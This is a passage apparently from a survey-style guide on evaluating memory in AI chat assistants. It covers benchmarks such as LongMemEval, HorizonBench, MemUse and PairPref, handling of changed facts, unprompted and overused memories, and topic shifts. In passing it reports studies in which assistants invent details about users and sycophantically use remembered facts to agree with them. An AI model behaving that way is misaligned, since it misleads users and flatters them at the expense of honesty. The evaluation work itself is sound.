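LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues released in 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. Language models wrote its conversations between pairs of invented people, using character descriptions and timelines of events, and human annotators then edited them. The questions cover single facts, combinations of facts, the order of events, common sense and world knowledge, and some are adversarial. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) lists LoCoMo's longest history at about 9,000 tokens and notes that none of its facts are updated over time. A current model can read that much text at once, so LoCoMo is now mainly useful for testing memory stores.

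Wu and colleagues objected that conversations between people poorly represent conversations with an assistant, and that LoCoMo had no questions about changed facts or about what the assistant had said. The 500 questions in their benchmark cover the five probe types above, plus recall of the assistant's statements ("Which restaurant did you suggest first?") and questions that call for a reply suited to the user's preferences.

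To build the benchmark, researchers listed 164 attributes of a user's life, and a language model wrote background paragraphs about them and proposed questions. Human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions, then broke each answer down into the statements it depends on. A model wrote both sides of a chat around each statement, and people checked and edited the chats. At test time, a program inserts these chats among unrelated ones, so the tester can choose the total length. The standard short version has about 115,000 tokens per question, and the long version has 500 chats with about 1.5 million tokens. Thirty questions are about facts the user never gave, and the researchers made these by altering existing questions to rest on a false premise. A language model judges the answers, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

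In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant chats, and 60.6% on the short version of the test. The questions were therefore manageable, and most of the errors came from the irrelevant chats around the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues also shortened 97 of the test conversations to three to six chats each and had people type them into commercial products. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it received the whole shortened history as input. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details in its notes, and Coze, a competing product, often failed to record facts that users gave indirectly.

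Those products have since changed a great deal. In May 2026, *Beyond Recall* (2026) reported that memory systems' published LongMemEval scores ranged from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the benchmark. Because all three vary, the range is of little help in judging which system is best. *Beyond Recall* also notes that the scores cover only facts stated explicitly in the conversation, not conclusions that a listener would draw from them.

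### When the user changes a fact

When a user changes a fact, the old version stays in the conversation history. At turn 8, the Istanbul conversation contains both 900 and 1,100 euros, and the assistant has to work out that the second amount replaced the first.

Guo and colleagues isolated this problem with a simple task. A text repeatedly assigns new values to the same variable, and unrelated lines keep the total length constant. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was nearly perfect when there were no reassignments, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values. Larger models handled more reassignments. With 256 old values, GPT-4o still answered with one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

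A single change of budget should therefore be easy for a current model, at least when the user asks for the amount directly. Guo and colleagues had to use much harder material to find the limits of newer models. In one test, a warehouse log records 2,048 operations that move parcels among 16 slots, and each move depends on the ones before it. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right parcel in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that reached the length limit. Both models were right all 40 times when they received the final state instead of the log. The task is closer to bookkeeping than to conversation, but a long chat in which someone moves one meeting, and then another that conflicts with it, has some of the same structure.

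The position of the old value also matters. In dialogues about preferences, a user mentioned an earlier choice again and clearly said it was no longer current. Moving that mention closer to the question, with the wording unchanged, raised the rate at which Qwen answered with the old choice from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never answered with the old choice in either position. In a live conversation, the assistant can also repeat the old value itself. If it writes "within your 900 euros" at turns 2 and 3, the history has three mentions of the old amount and one of the new. The tester should count these mentions in the finished transcript, because they can't be predicted from the schedule.

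Free answers are better than multiple-choice answers for finding out why an assistant fails, because multiple choice can hide its use of outdated preferences. On another set of questions about changed preferences, Qwen was about equally accurate in both formats. But 82.1% of its wrong free answers gave an old preference, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers.

A model that answers with an old value may still have registered the update. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state. When Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, so most of the information was there, but the model had selected the wrong value. They also found that Qwen gave more attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one) to old values when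 it failed. Shifting attention toward the current value corrected most of these errors in several small models.

A user can also withdraw a detail without replacing it. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests this with sets of three histories that differ only in whether a preference is still active, withdrawn or replaced. The question and the four possible answers stay the same. In the trip conversation, the traveller could leave the 900 euros unchanged, say "forget the 900, my sister's paying", or raise the amount to 1,100. An assistant that always gives the latest amount mentioned would pass the first and third versions but fail the second, so a test that includes only replacements would not detect the error.

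### Locating the error in a memory store

When a chatbot needs a fact from an earlier chat, it can answer wrongly because it failed to store the fact, retrieve it or use it. If the fact has since changed, the chatbot may also have missed the update, for example by storing 900 euros but not the later change to 1,100.

Chen and colleagues separate these cases with an answer key for each stage. They generated 20 users with invented lives spanning ten to twenty years, and recorded every fact that a memory system should store and every change it should make. The tester feeds in one chat at a time. After each chat that has entries in the key, the tester checks three things:

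1. *Extraction*: which of the facts in the key are now in the store, and whether the system stored anything false.
2. *Updating*: for each changed fact, whether the system updated the entry correctly, updated it wrongly or missed the change.
3. *Answering*: whether a model gives the right answer from the entries that the system fetches.

Some chats contain traps, in which the assistant mentions an untrue detail about the user and the user neither confirms nor denies it. A good system should not store that detail. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens per user, and the long version adds irrelevant dialogue until each history reaches a million tokens. The table gives percentage results for four of the six systems, with the medium version first and the long version second.

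| System | Facts stored | False details ignored | Changes made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 56.8 → 87.7 | 25.5 → 1.5 | 53.0 → 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 → 6.2 | 80.8 → 85.4 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 35.3 → 33.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 → 53.0 | 51.8 → 36.9 | 16.4 → 17.0 | 54.1 → 53.8 |
| MemOS | 74.1 → 81.9 | 44.9 → 28.9 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 67.2 → 64.4 |

Mem0's drop on the long version starts at extraction. It stored only 3% of the facts, so it could hardly update them or answer questions about them. Its resistance to false details improved because it stored so little of anything. MemOS stored the most true facts but also the most false ones.

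A low rate of wrong updates is easy to misread, because a system can also miss changes entirely. All six systems made wrong updates less than 2% of the time, but Mem0 missed 98.5% of the changes in the long version. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed changes to poor extraction, because a system can't replace a fact it never stored. To measure updating by itself, a tester could count only the changes whose old value was in the store.

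Their third stage also doesn't separate a failure to fetch the right entry from a failure to use it. Logging the fetched entries would show which happened. Six of the nine researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system with the best answers in the table. The data and code are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

The results by question type are consistent with this. Most systems did relatively well at recognising unknown facts and false premises, and worse at combining facts and handling changes, according to *给AI装上记忆，它就真的记对了吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A system that has stored almost nothing can still answer correctly when the user never gave the information.

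### Changes that the user only implies

People often mention an event without saying what it changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can infer from such events that a user's preferences have changed. One simulated user likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questioning. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant has to choose the reply that fits her new preference.

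A program keeps a record of each user's preferences over six months. A life event has a 15% chance of changing between two and five related preferences, and a short conversation then mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences and may express them. To make the rate of change realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. By their definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed people's preferences.

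The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with around 4,300 turns of history. Every question offers five replies that suit different preferences. If the user's preference has changed since they first expressed it, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. The researchers kept a question only if five models all answered it incorrectly without the full history.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Some scores fall below chance because the filter selects questions whose right answer looks wrong without the history. Loosening the filter to keep questions that only three of its five models had missed raised the average score by 11.9 points.

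All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Both effects are consistent but small. Most of the difficulty must come from something other than the change, because the models did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed.

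A smaller experiment within the same work is better evidence about updating. For 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the relevant conversations, with a median length of about 5,300 tokens. They scored 27.0% and 58.0%, slightly less than with the full history, so the length of the history was not the problem. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, evidently because the models had failed to infer it. Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra missed about half the questions.

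Some of the intended inferences are also debatable. For example, someone who becomes a chief executive may still prefer Socratic discussion. Li and colleagues gave three annotators the old preference and the user's message about the event, and asked them to pick the new preference from five values. The majority picked the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions. This shows that most of the changes can be inferred, but the annotators had an easier task than the models, which had to find the event themselves and match a preference to a full reply.

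Memory systems that search for similar text have trouble here because the conversation about the promotion has little in common with a question about being respected or liked. A standard keyword search found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nine to twelve points lower on changed preferences when any of the four methods replaced the full history with ten selected turns.

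A test should therefore treat stated and implied changes as separate probe types. They are easiest to compare when the implied change has only one reasonable interpretation. At turn 7, the traveller could say "I can go up to 1,100 euros now" in one version and "my sister's adding 200 to the flight money" in the other. Both raise the flight budget from 900 to 1,100 euros, so the rest of the conversation can stay the same.

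### Accuracy by distance and probe type

Suppose a tester runs 50 probes of each of the five types at each of three distances (2, 10 and 40 turns), or 750 probes for each assistant. For a changed fact, the tester counts the distance from the change, not from the original statement. For a fact never given, the distance is the length of the history. The invented results below are the percentages of right answers for two assistants.

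| Probe type | A: 2 turns | A: 10 turns | A: 40 turns | B: 2 turns | B: 10 turns | B: 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 100 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Facts from several turns | 96 | 88 | 74 | 92 | 92 | 90 |
| Order in time | 92 | 84 | 76 | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| Changed fact | 94 | 66 | 32 | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| Fact never given | 98 | 98 | 98 | 60 | 58 | 58 |

Each assistant answers 645 of the 750 probes correctly (86.0%), but they have very different faults. Assistant A loses track of changes as the conversation gets longer. Assistant B handles changes well at any distance but invents an answer about 40% of the time when the user never gave the fact. Averaging over the probe types at each distance would show that A declines from 96% to 75%, but not that changed facts account for more than half of that drop.

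The average also depends on how many probes of each type the tester includes. In LongMemEval, 30 of the 500 questions (6%) are about facts the user never gave, compared with 20% in this example. If the share here were also 6% and the other four types were weighted equally, assistant B would score about 91% and assistant A about 84%, with their accuracy on each type unchanged.

A finer breakdown leaves fewer probes in each cell. With 50 probes, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a difference between 88% and 92% in a single cell could easily be chance. Assistant A's fall from 94% to 32% on changed facts is far too large to be chance. To find its cause, the tester would count how many of the 34 wrong answers at 40 turns gave the old value.

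## Testing whether remembered details are used at the right moment

When asked directly about the traveller's diet, the assistant only has to find that fact. When she asks for a restaurant, the assistant also has to notice that her diet matters. *Unprompted use* means using an earlier detail because it is relevant, even though the user didn't ask for it.

A chatbot can recall facts about a user when asked, yet often fail to use the same facts unprompted. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested both abilities on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the test of use is a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences plainly, GPT-4o recalled 99% of them but acted on only 38% of those it recalled. The best of the 16 systems,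 Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds. Health preferences had the lowest rate of use, perhaps because connecting a pollen allergy to a picnic site takes more steps than connecting a favourite cuisine to a restaurant.

Feng and colleagues also examined why the memory system Mem0, running on GPT-4o-mini, failed. They repeated the use test on the 722 cases in which it had recalled a preference but not acted on it, this time adding information to the input. Adding the original conversation fixed 31% of the cases, so better retrieval would have fixed these. Adding a plain statement of the preference fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, the model still did not act on the preference.

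### Writing a cue and scoring the reply

A test of unprompted use needs a *cue*, a user message that makes the earlier detail relevant without asking for it. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions that he is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Many turns later, he asks whether to start a new TV series that everyone is talking about. Either yes or no would be a sensible answer if he hadn't mentioned the exam, but because he did, the chatbot should advise against starting the series.

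To produce such pairs, a language model wrote short dialogues that imply something lasting about a user, and people kept the ones worth remembering. The model then wrote a cue for each. A program discarded pairs whose cue and dialogue were too similar in wording or meaning, because a simple search could match them. People then checked that a helpful reply depended on the earlier dialogue. The remaining pairs were inserted into long LoCoMo conversations, and the assistant wasn't told that the cue was a memory test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 26% of these tests, compared with 72% of LoCoMo's ordinary questions. That model dates from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

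The same method works for the traveller. "Can you find us a restaurant for the first evening?" is a good cue because most restaurants in Istanbul serve meat, so her diet changes the right answer. Asking "Where can we get breakfast?" would be a poor test of whether the chatbot remembers her diet, because many breakfast places would suit her anyway.

The judge should then check whether the reply fits the fact, and not whether it mentions the fact. A reply that recommends a vegetarian restaurant without comment has used her diet perfectly well. It may also have been lucky, so this test needs the same control as direct questioning, a run without the planted message. Suppose 30% of the suggestions suit a vegetarian without the diet in the history, and 65% do with it. If the assistant uses the diet in a share $x$ of its replies and always gets those right, then

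$$x + 0.30\,(1 - x) = 0.65,$$

which gives $x = 0.5$. The assistant used the diet about half the time, although it passed almost two-thirds of the tests.

Feng and colleagues dealt with luck differently. Their judge compared each reply with one the same model wrote without memory, and decided whether the reply with memory took better account of the preference. This works for open-ended requests such as the picnic, where a correct answer is hard to define in advance. However, a reply can be judged better for mentioning the allergy even if it then recommends a meadow in full bloom.

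### MemUse

These users are all invented, so the tests can't show whether real users care. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied this with 40 people who kept a diary by chatting with "Luke", a companion that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. From November 2025 to February 2026, they had 1,872 sessions with Luke and rated them from 1 to 7.

A program randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups. In the simplest, Luke received only a summary of earlier conversations. Three set-ups added the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's earlier turns to the summary. The other three searched the same portions of the history and added the ten turns closest in meaning to the current message.

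Sumida and colleagues tested each set-up's recall with questions from LoCoMo and two similar benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but satisfaction did not change. They excluded 11 users from the satisfaction comparison, mostly people who gave nearly the same rating every time. In the remaining 1,270 sessions, satisfaction with the other set-ups differed from satisfaction with the summary alone by at most about 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings. The study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations most of the time, but it would usually have missed a difference of 0.1.

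One likely reason is that users rarely mentioned earlier sessions. A language model searched the transcripts for explicit references to them, and human reviewers confirmed 147, or 1.4% of the users' 10,795 turns. Sumida and colleagues describe this as the natural rate at which users invoke memory. In contrast, four earlier benchmarks attach a test question to 15% to 24% of user turns.

Users themselves referred back in only 73 of the 147 cases behind the 1.4% figure, or about 0.7% of turns. In 66 of the others, Luke brought up the earlier topic, and the remaining eight were reactions such as "You remembered!". But the search could only find explicit wording such as "as I mentioned before". It would have missed a user who had mentioned a peanut allergy and later asked for a Thai recipe, so memory probably mattered in more turns than these percentages count.

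After dropping one case in which the user seemed to have pasted AI-written text, they turned the remaining 72 into a benchmark. In one of them, Luke had recommended Bruno Mars as upbeat music and four Japanese musicians for relaxing. In a later session, the user planned to relax with "the music Luke recommended the other day". With the full history in its input, the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, and hoped the music would bring some calm. The benchmark applies three measures to this moment:

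- *Natural integration* is a judge's yes-or-no decision on whether the reply shows memory of the topic. This reply fails, because it would suit any music.
- *Direct questioning* gives the same model the same input and asks for the facts, such as which upbeat artist Luke recommended. The model named Bruno Mars and all four Japanese musicians.
- *Reference* is the share of those facts that appear in the conversational reply. Here it is none out of four.

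The table gives the results for all 72 moments (316 questions) next to the scores on the other benchmarks. Satisfaction is in standard deviations from each user's average, and everything else is in percent.

| Luke's memory | Other benchmarks | Direct questioning | Reference | Natural integration | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7 | 44.9 | 7.9 | 23.6 | +0.02 |
| Summary and top 10% of turns | 40.4 | 53.0 | 5.6 | 25.0 | +0.05 |
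| Summary and top 50% | 65.9 | 72.4 | 7.2 | 25.0 | +0.02 |
| Summary and all turns | 70.1 | 78.8 | 7.9 | 22.2 | −0.04 |
| Summary and search of top 10% | 40.6 | 49.2 | 7.0 | 27.8 | +0.04 |
| Summary and search of top 50% | 61.0 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 25.0 | −0.04 |
| Summary and search of all turns | 63.7 | 62.2 | 7.3 | 26.4 | −0.02 |

With the full history, the model could answer 78.8% of the questions about the facts but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its replies. This 71-point gap exaggerates the problem, because Luke was told to write one or two sentences and each moment comes with three to five facts. A friend who answered "Enjoy the Sakamoto!" could have remembered every fact and still left out most of them.

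Natural integration is a fairer measure, but the score depends heavily on the judge. A stricter judge accepted 25% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, and a more lenient one accepted 76% of the same replies. Replies also seem to score higher for phrases that merely sound like remembering. An instruction to respond to references with specific details raised the score by 16 points even when Luke had only the summary, which lacked most of the details.

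The breakdown of the 72 replies with the full history is therefore more convincing than either percentage. The model ignored the reference in 28 replies, invented details in 17, recalled only the gist in 19, gave correct details in 6, and admitted that it didn't remember in 2. Even if the gist counts as a success, more than half of the replies failed.

### Did users prefer replies that used memory?

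Sumida and colleagues compared memory use with user satisfaction in 48 sessions. Natural integration of remembered details had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the user's rating (p = .046), while accuracy on direct questions had almost no correlation with it (0.03). Users rated sessions about half a standard deviation higher when Luke used the memory.

This is weak evidence, because only 11 of the 48 sessions contained a success. Relabelling one session, which had one success among three moments, raises the p-value from .046 to .088. A model that allows for differences between users gives p = .082. Nobody assigned successes at random either, so a good conversation may have led to both the better reply and the higher rating.

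The gap between recall and use is better supported, and it also appears in stronger models. With the full history, GPT-5.5 answered 82.9% of the questions correctly and showed memory in 52.1% of its replies. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 72.3% and 37.0%. In all three models, replacing the summary with the full history raised accuracy on direct questions by more than 30 points but barely changed how often replies showed memory. Two memory systems raised this rate more than the longer histories did. With GPT-4.1-mini still writing the replies, it was 58.3% with Mem0 and 56.9% with Letta.

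Another experiment suggests that much of the difficulty lies in writing the reply. GPT-4.1-mini first listed the details the user might be referring to, then wrote its reply with that list in its input. The list contained the right details in 48 cases, but the model left them out of its reply in 37 of those.

The satisfaction result may not apply to other assistants. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and 37 of the 40 users were women. Every set-up included a summary, so the study can't show how users would rate a companion with no memory. People who keep a diary may want sympathy more than the name of a musician. A travel assistant that forgets a user's diet makes a more serious mistake, and its users would probably be less forgiving.

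### Details in the wrong place

Luke also brought up old topics when it shouldn't have. When one user wrote "See you next time! Good night", Luke praised them for eating more vegetables while caring for a sick son. The details were correct, but the user was ending the conversation. Sessions with mistimed reminders had ratings about half a standard deviation below the user's average, although there were only eight such sessions. Well-timed reminders had no visible benefit.

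Besides irrelevance, Hu and colleagues test for two other forms of overuse: repetition, which makes up just over half of their 1,700 cases, and sycophancy, in which the assistant uses what it knows about the user to agree with them. They also ran LoCoMo, because an assistant with no memory would look ideal on the overuse tests alone.

How much a chatbot should use a remembered detail also varies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes cases where a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. In one example, a user wants a gift for a cat, and the model leans towards party ideas because the user likes lively reunions. Stronger models overused preferences more in this test, possibly because they attend more to everything in their input. Better recall may therefore make overuse worse.

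The best evidence that using memories more isn't always better comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the person's memories and one without. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. When it was encouraged to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

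The researchers picked questions for which memory made a large difference to the answer, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Automatic judges also chose answers with memory more often than people did. Among pairs with a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2, which had access to the memories, chose it 67.2% of the time. A tester who relies on such a judge to compare replies may reward overuse of memory.

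### PairPref

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests both use and overuse of remembered preferences. Each of its 1,227 pairs puts the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who likes food hot enough to numb the mouth asks what to order at a noodle place. In one situation, nobody else is eating from the bowl. In the other, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, so a milder dish is the better order even though the user still likes hot food.

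Let $U_{\text{fit}}$ be the percentage of fitting situations in which the assistant uses the preference, and $U_{\text{unfit}}$ the percentage of unfitting ones in which it does so. The score is

$$\Delta = U_{\text{fit}} - U_{\text{unfit}}.$$

Suppose a test has ten pairs of situations, each with one where using the preference is fitting and one where it isn't. An assistant that always uses the preference scores $100 - 100 = 0$, and one that never uses it scores $0 - 0 = 0$. An assistant that uses it in eight of the fitting situations and two of the unfitting ones scores $80 - 20 = 60$. A test with only fitting situations would have given full marks to the assistant that always uses the preference, and a test with only unfitting ones would have given full marks to the assistant that never does.

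In the first of two test formats, the models chose from the same four replies in both situations. In the second, they wrote their own answers, and another model judged how much each answer relied on the preference. Lu and colleagues left out pairs with answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish for eating alone and another for company. "Both right" in the table means that the model used the preference only where it fitted and that both answers suited their situations.

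| Model | Choice: used where fitting (%) | Choice: used where unfitting (%) | Choice: score | Own answer: score | Own answer: both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 64.9 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 57.6 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 56.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 56.0 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
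| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 51.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

When choosing a reply, the models differed mainly in how often they used a remembered preference where it didn't fit. Grok 4.6 used preferences that fit the situation about as often as the other models did, and its low score comes almost entirely from using ones that didn't fit.

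The scores for choosing a reply slightly overstate how well the models use preferences. Five of the models repeated the test without seeing any preferences and still scored between 28 and 37. Some replies suit the situation better regardless of preferences, since someone eating alone is more likely to want extra chilies. A score of 57 is therefore less impressive than it would be if models without the preferences scored near zero.

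When the models wrote their own answers, they nearly always used the preference, and in 71% to 92% of the pairs they used it in both situations. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing from a set of replies but scored lowest when it wrote its own. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. When Opus 5 had four replies to choose from, it picked the ordinary house coffee. In its own answer, it wrote "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on food and walking to another coffee shop later.

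The judge counted this as a failure, though someone that particular about coffee might welcome the advice. No humans checked the judge's decisions on these answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. But its ratings did depend on whether the models had memories. For the six models that also answered without them, its average rating for preference use was between 8 and 16 out of 100, compared with 65 to 88 with memories. The models therefore probably do overuse preferences, even if some individual verdicts are too harsh.

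A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, had mixed effects. When choosing an answer, Opus 5 used preferences less often both where they didn't fit (3.6%, down from 11.5%) and where they did (67.6%, down from 76.4%). It became more cautious but no better at telling the situations apart, and its score fell slightly, from 64.9 to 64.0. GPT-6 Astra benefited when writing its own answers, getting both situations right in 26.8% of the pairs, up from 17.9%.

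### Three tests for each fact

A memory test should check whether the assistant uses a fact where it fits, leaves it out where it doesn't, and can recall it when asked. All three checks should use the same fact, because otherwise a failure could mean only that one fact was harder to remember than another.

For the traveller's diet, the use and non-use tests can share the request "Which restaurant would be good?" In the use test, she first writes that she and her child are free on Friday evening, so the chatbot should consider her diet. In the non-use test, she first writes that her brother is taking his colleagues out on Friday without her and that they eat everything, so the chatbot should not apply her diet. In the recall test, she asks "What did I say about my diet?" As with other recall questions, each test should run in its own copy of the history.

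The combination of results helps to locate the fault:

| Uses the diet for her own dinner | Leaves it out for her brother's | Recalls it when asked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant uses the diet appropriately |
| No | Yes | Yes | It can find the diet but doesn't notice that it matters |
| Yes | No | Yes | It applies the diet to everyone |
| No | Yes | No | The diet is missing from its input, or it can't find it there |
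| Yes | Yes | No | A lucky suggestion, or a badly worded recall question |

In the fourth row, the assistant passes the non-use test only because it has nothing to overuse, so a non-use score means little without the other two scores. A single run can also produce any of these patterns by chance. A restaurant that suits her brother's colleagues may happen to be vegetarian, so the non-use test, like the use test, needs a comparison run that leaves out the diet.

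The brother's dinner is a harder non-use test than the visa question in the original conversation because the subject is still food. An assistant that passes the visa test and fails the dinner test can keep the diet out of unrelated subjects, but doesn't check whose meal it is planning.

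## Testing changes of topic and changed requests

When a user changes the subject or revises a request during a conversation, some of what they said earlier still applies and some doesn't. A test therefore has to specify which details matter at each turn.

### What to keep, drop and restore

A *refinement* adjusts the current request, a *pivot* starts a new subject, and a *return* goes back to an earlier one. Users also *interleave* two unfinished subjects by moving between them, *withdraw* requests, and *reverse* changes they have just suggested. The table shows each move in the Istanbul conversation, with two messages added to illustrate withdrawing and reversing.

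| Move | The traveller | Keep or restore | Leave out of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement (turn 3) | Wants to leave after nine | Route, month, two seats, 900 euros | Flights before nine |
| Pivot (turn 4) | Asks about a visa | Perhaps the child | Diet, flight times, budget |
| Return (turn 8) | Asks which flight to book | Route, month, two seats, after nine, 1,100 euros | Restaurants, the old 900 euros |
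| Interleaving (turn 7) | Raises the flight budget while discussing restaurants | Both subjects, with the new amount attached to the flights | More expensive restaurants |
| Withdrawal | "Forget the restaurant, we'll eat at the hotel" | The diet, for later meals | Further restaurant suggestions |
| Reversal | "Maybe we could leave at seven. No, keep it after nine" | After nine | Seven o'clock |

Dropping a detail means leaving it out of the current reply but keeping it for later ones. The diet, for example, is irrelevant at turn 4 but matters again at turn 5. A new subject can also share details with the old one, as when the traveller moves from visas to restaurants but is still going to Istanbul with a child. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes this overlap in its definition of a switch. In its example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York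 then asks to book a table, and the city still applies.

Similarity between a reply and the previous one therefore can't measure topic continuity. An assistant that answers the visa question with more flights would score very well. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measured the similarity between a model's final answer and its preceding reply, and found about the same distribution whether the earlier text was sound or misleading. High similarity can mean the model is staying on the user's subject or repeating a mistake.

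### Labelling the move and selecting earlier turns

One way to test topic continuity is to ask the model what kind of move the user has just made and which earlier turns matter for the answer. Before current chatbots existed, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *TIAGE*, had people mark the topic shifts in PersonaChat, a collection of small talk. A shift occurs every four or five turns on average, according to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022). A model trained on the labels detected the shifts fairly easily, but the dialogue systems of the time had trouble choosing when to change topic themselves.

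TopiOCQA, a later dataset, consists of questions and answers about Wikipedia. Its 3,920 conversations average 13 turns and four Wikipedia pages each, according to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025). Its labels show whether a turn starts a new topic, returns to an earlier one or stays on the same topic. *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search* (2023) used these labels to count earlier questions as relevant if they were on the same topic. *CompCQR* (2026) tested a search method on TopiOCQA. The method did slightly better on turns with a topic shift than on other turns when it used GPT-4.1-mini, but slightly worse when it used the small Llama 3.1 8B.

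To score the selection of earlier turns, let $G$ be the set of turns that are relevant and $\hat G$ the set the model selects. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap \hat G|}{|\hat G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap \hat G|}{|G|}.$$

At turn 8, the traveller asks which flight to book, and the relevant turns are 1, 2, 3 and 7. If the assistant selects turns 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, three of its five choices are relevant, so its precision is 60%. It has found three of the four relevant turns, so its recall is 75%. It missed turn 1, which mentions the child, so it may compare fares for one person. If it had selected all seven earlier turns, its recall would be 100% and its precision 57%.

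Even if the assistant selects exactly the relevant turns, it still has to separate the relevant facts within them from the rest. Turn 1 is relevant because it mentions the child and the month, but it also contains the diet and the outdated 900 euros. To test whether the assistant separates these, a tester has to list individual facts instead of turns.

After a complete change of subject, no earlier turn is relevant, so $G$ is empty and recall is undefined. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an *over-carry rate*, the share of pivots at which a model selects at least one earlier turn. The study is by Netflix researchers, for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

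The researchers created pivots by joining the openings of two unrelated conversations. They labelled the first message from the second conversation as a pivot and all other messages as refinements. They made 625 joined conversations from TopiOCQA and 330 from Multi-Session Chat (MSC), in which people talk as invented characters. At each turn, a model wrote a short answer, labelled the message as a pivot or refinement, and listed the relevant earlier messages.

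The F1 score for the labels is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of reported pivots that are real and recall $R$ is the share of real pivots that the model reports. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | TopiOCQA: pivot F1 | TopiOCQA: over-carry (%) | MSC: pivot F1 | MSC: over-carry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 10.9 |
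| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2 | 0.55 | 94.5 |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 24.8 |

GPT-4o-mini shows the clearest gap between the two skills. It had the best pivot labels of all ten models on MSC, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every pivot. Phi-4 had the opposite problem on TopiOCQA, where it almost never selected old messages at a pivot but labelled poorly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

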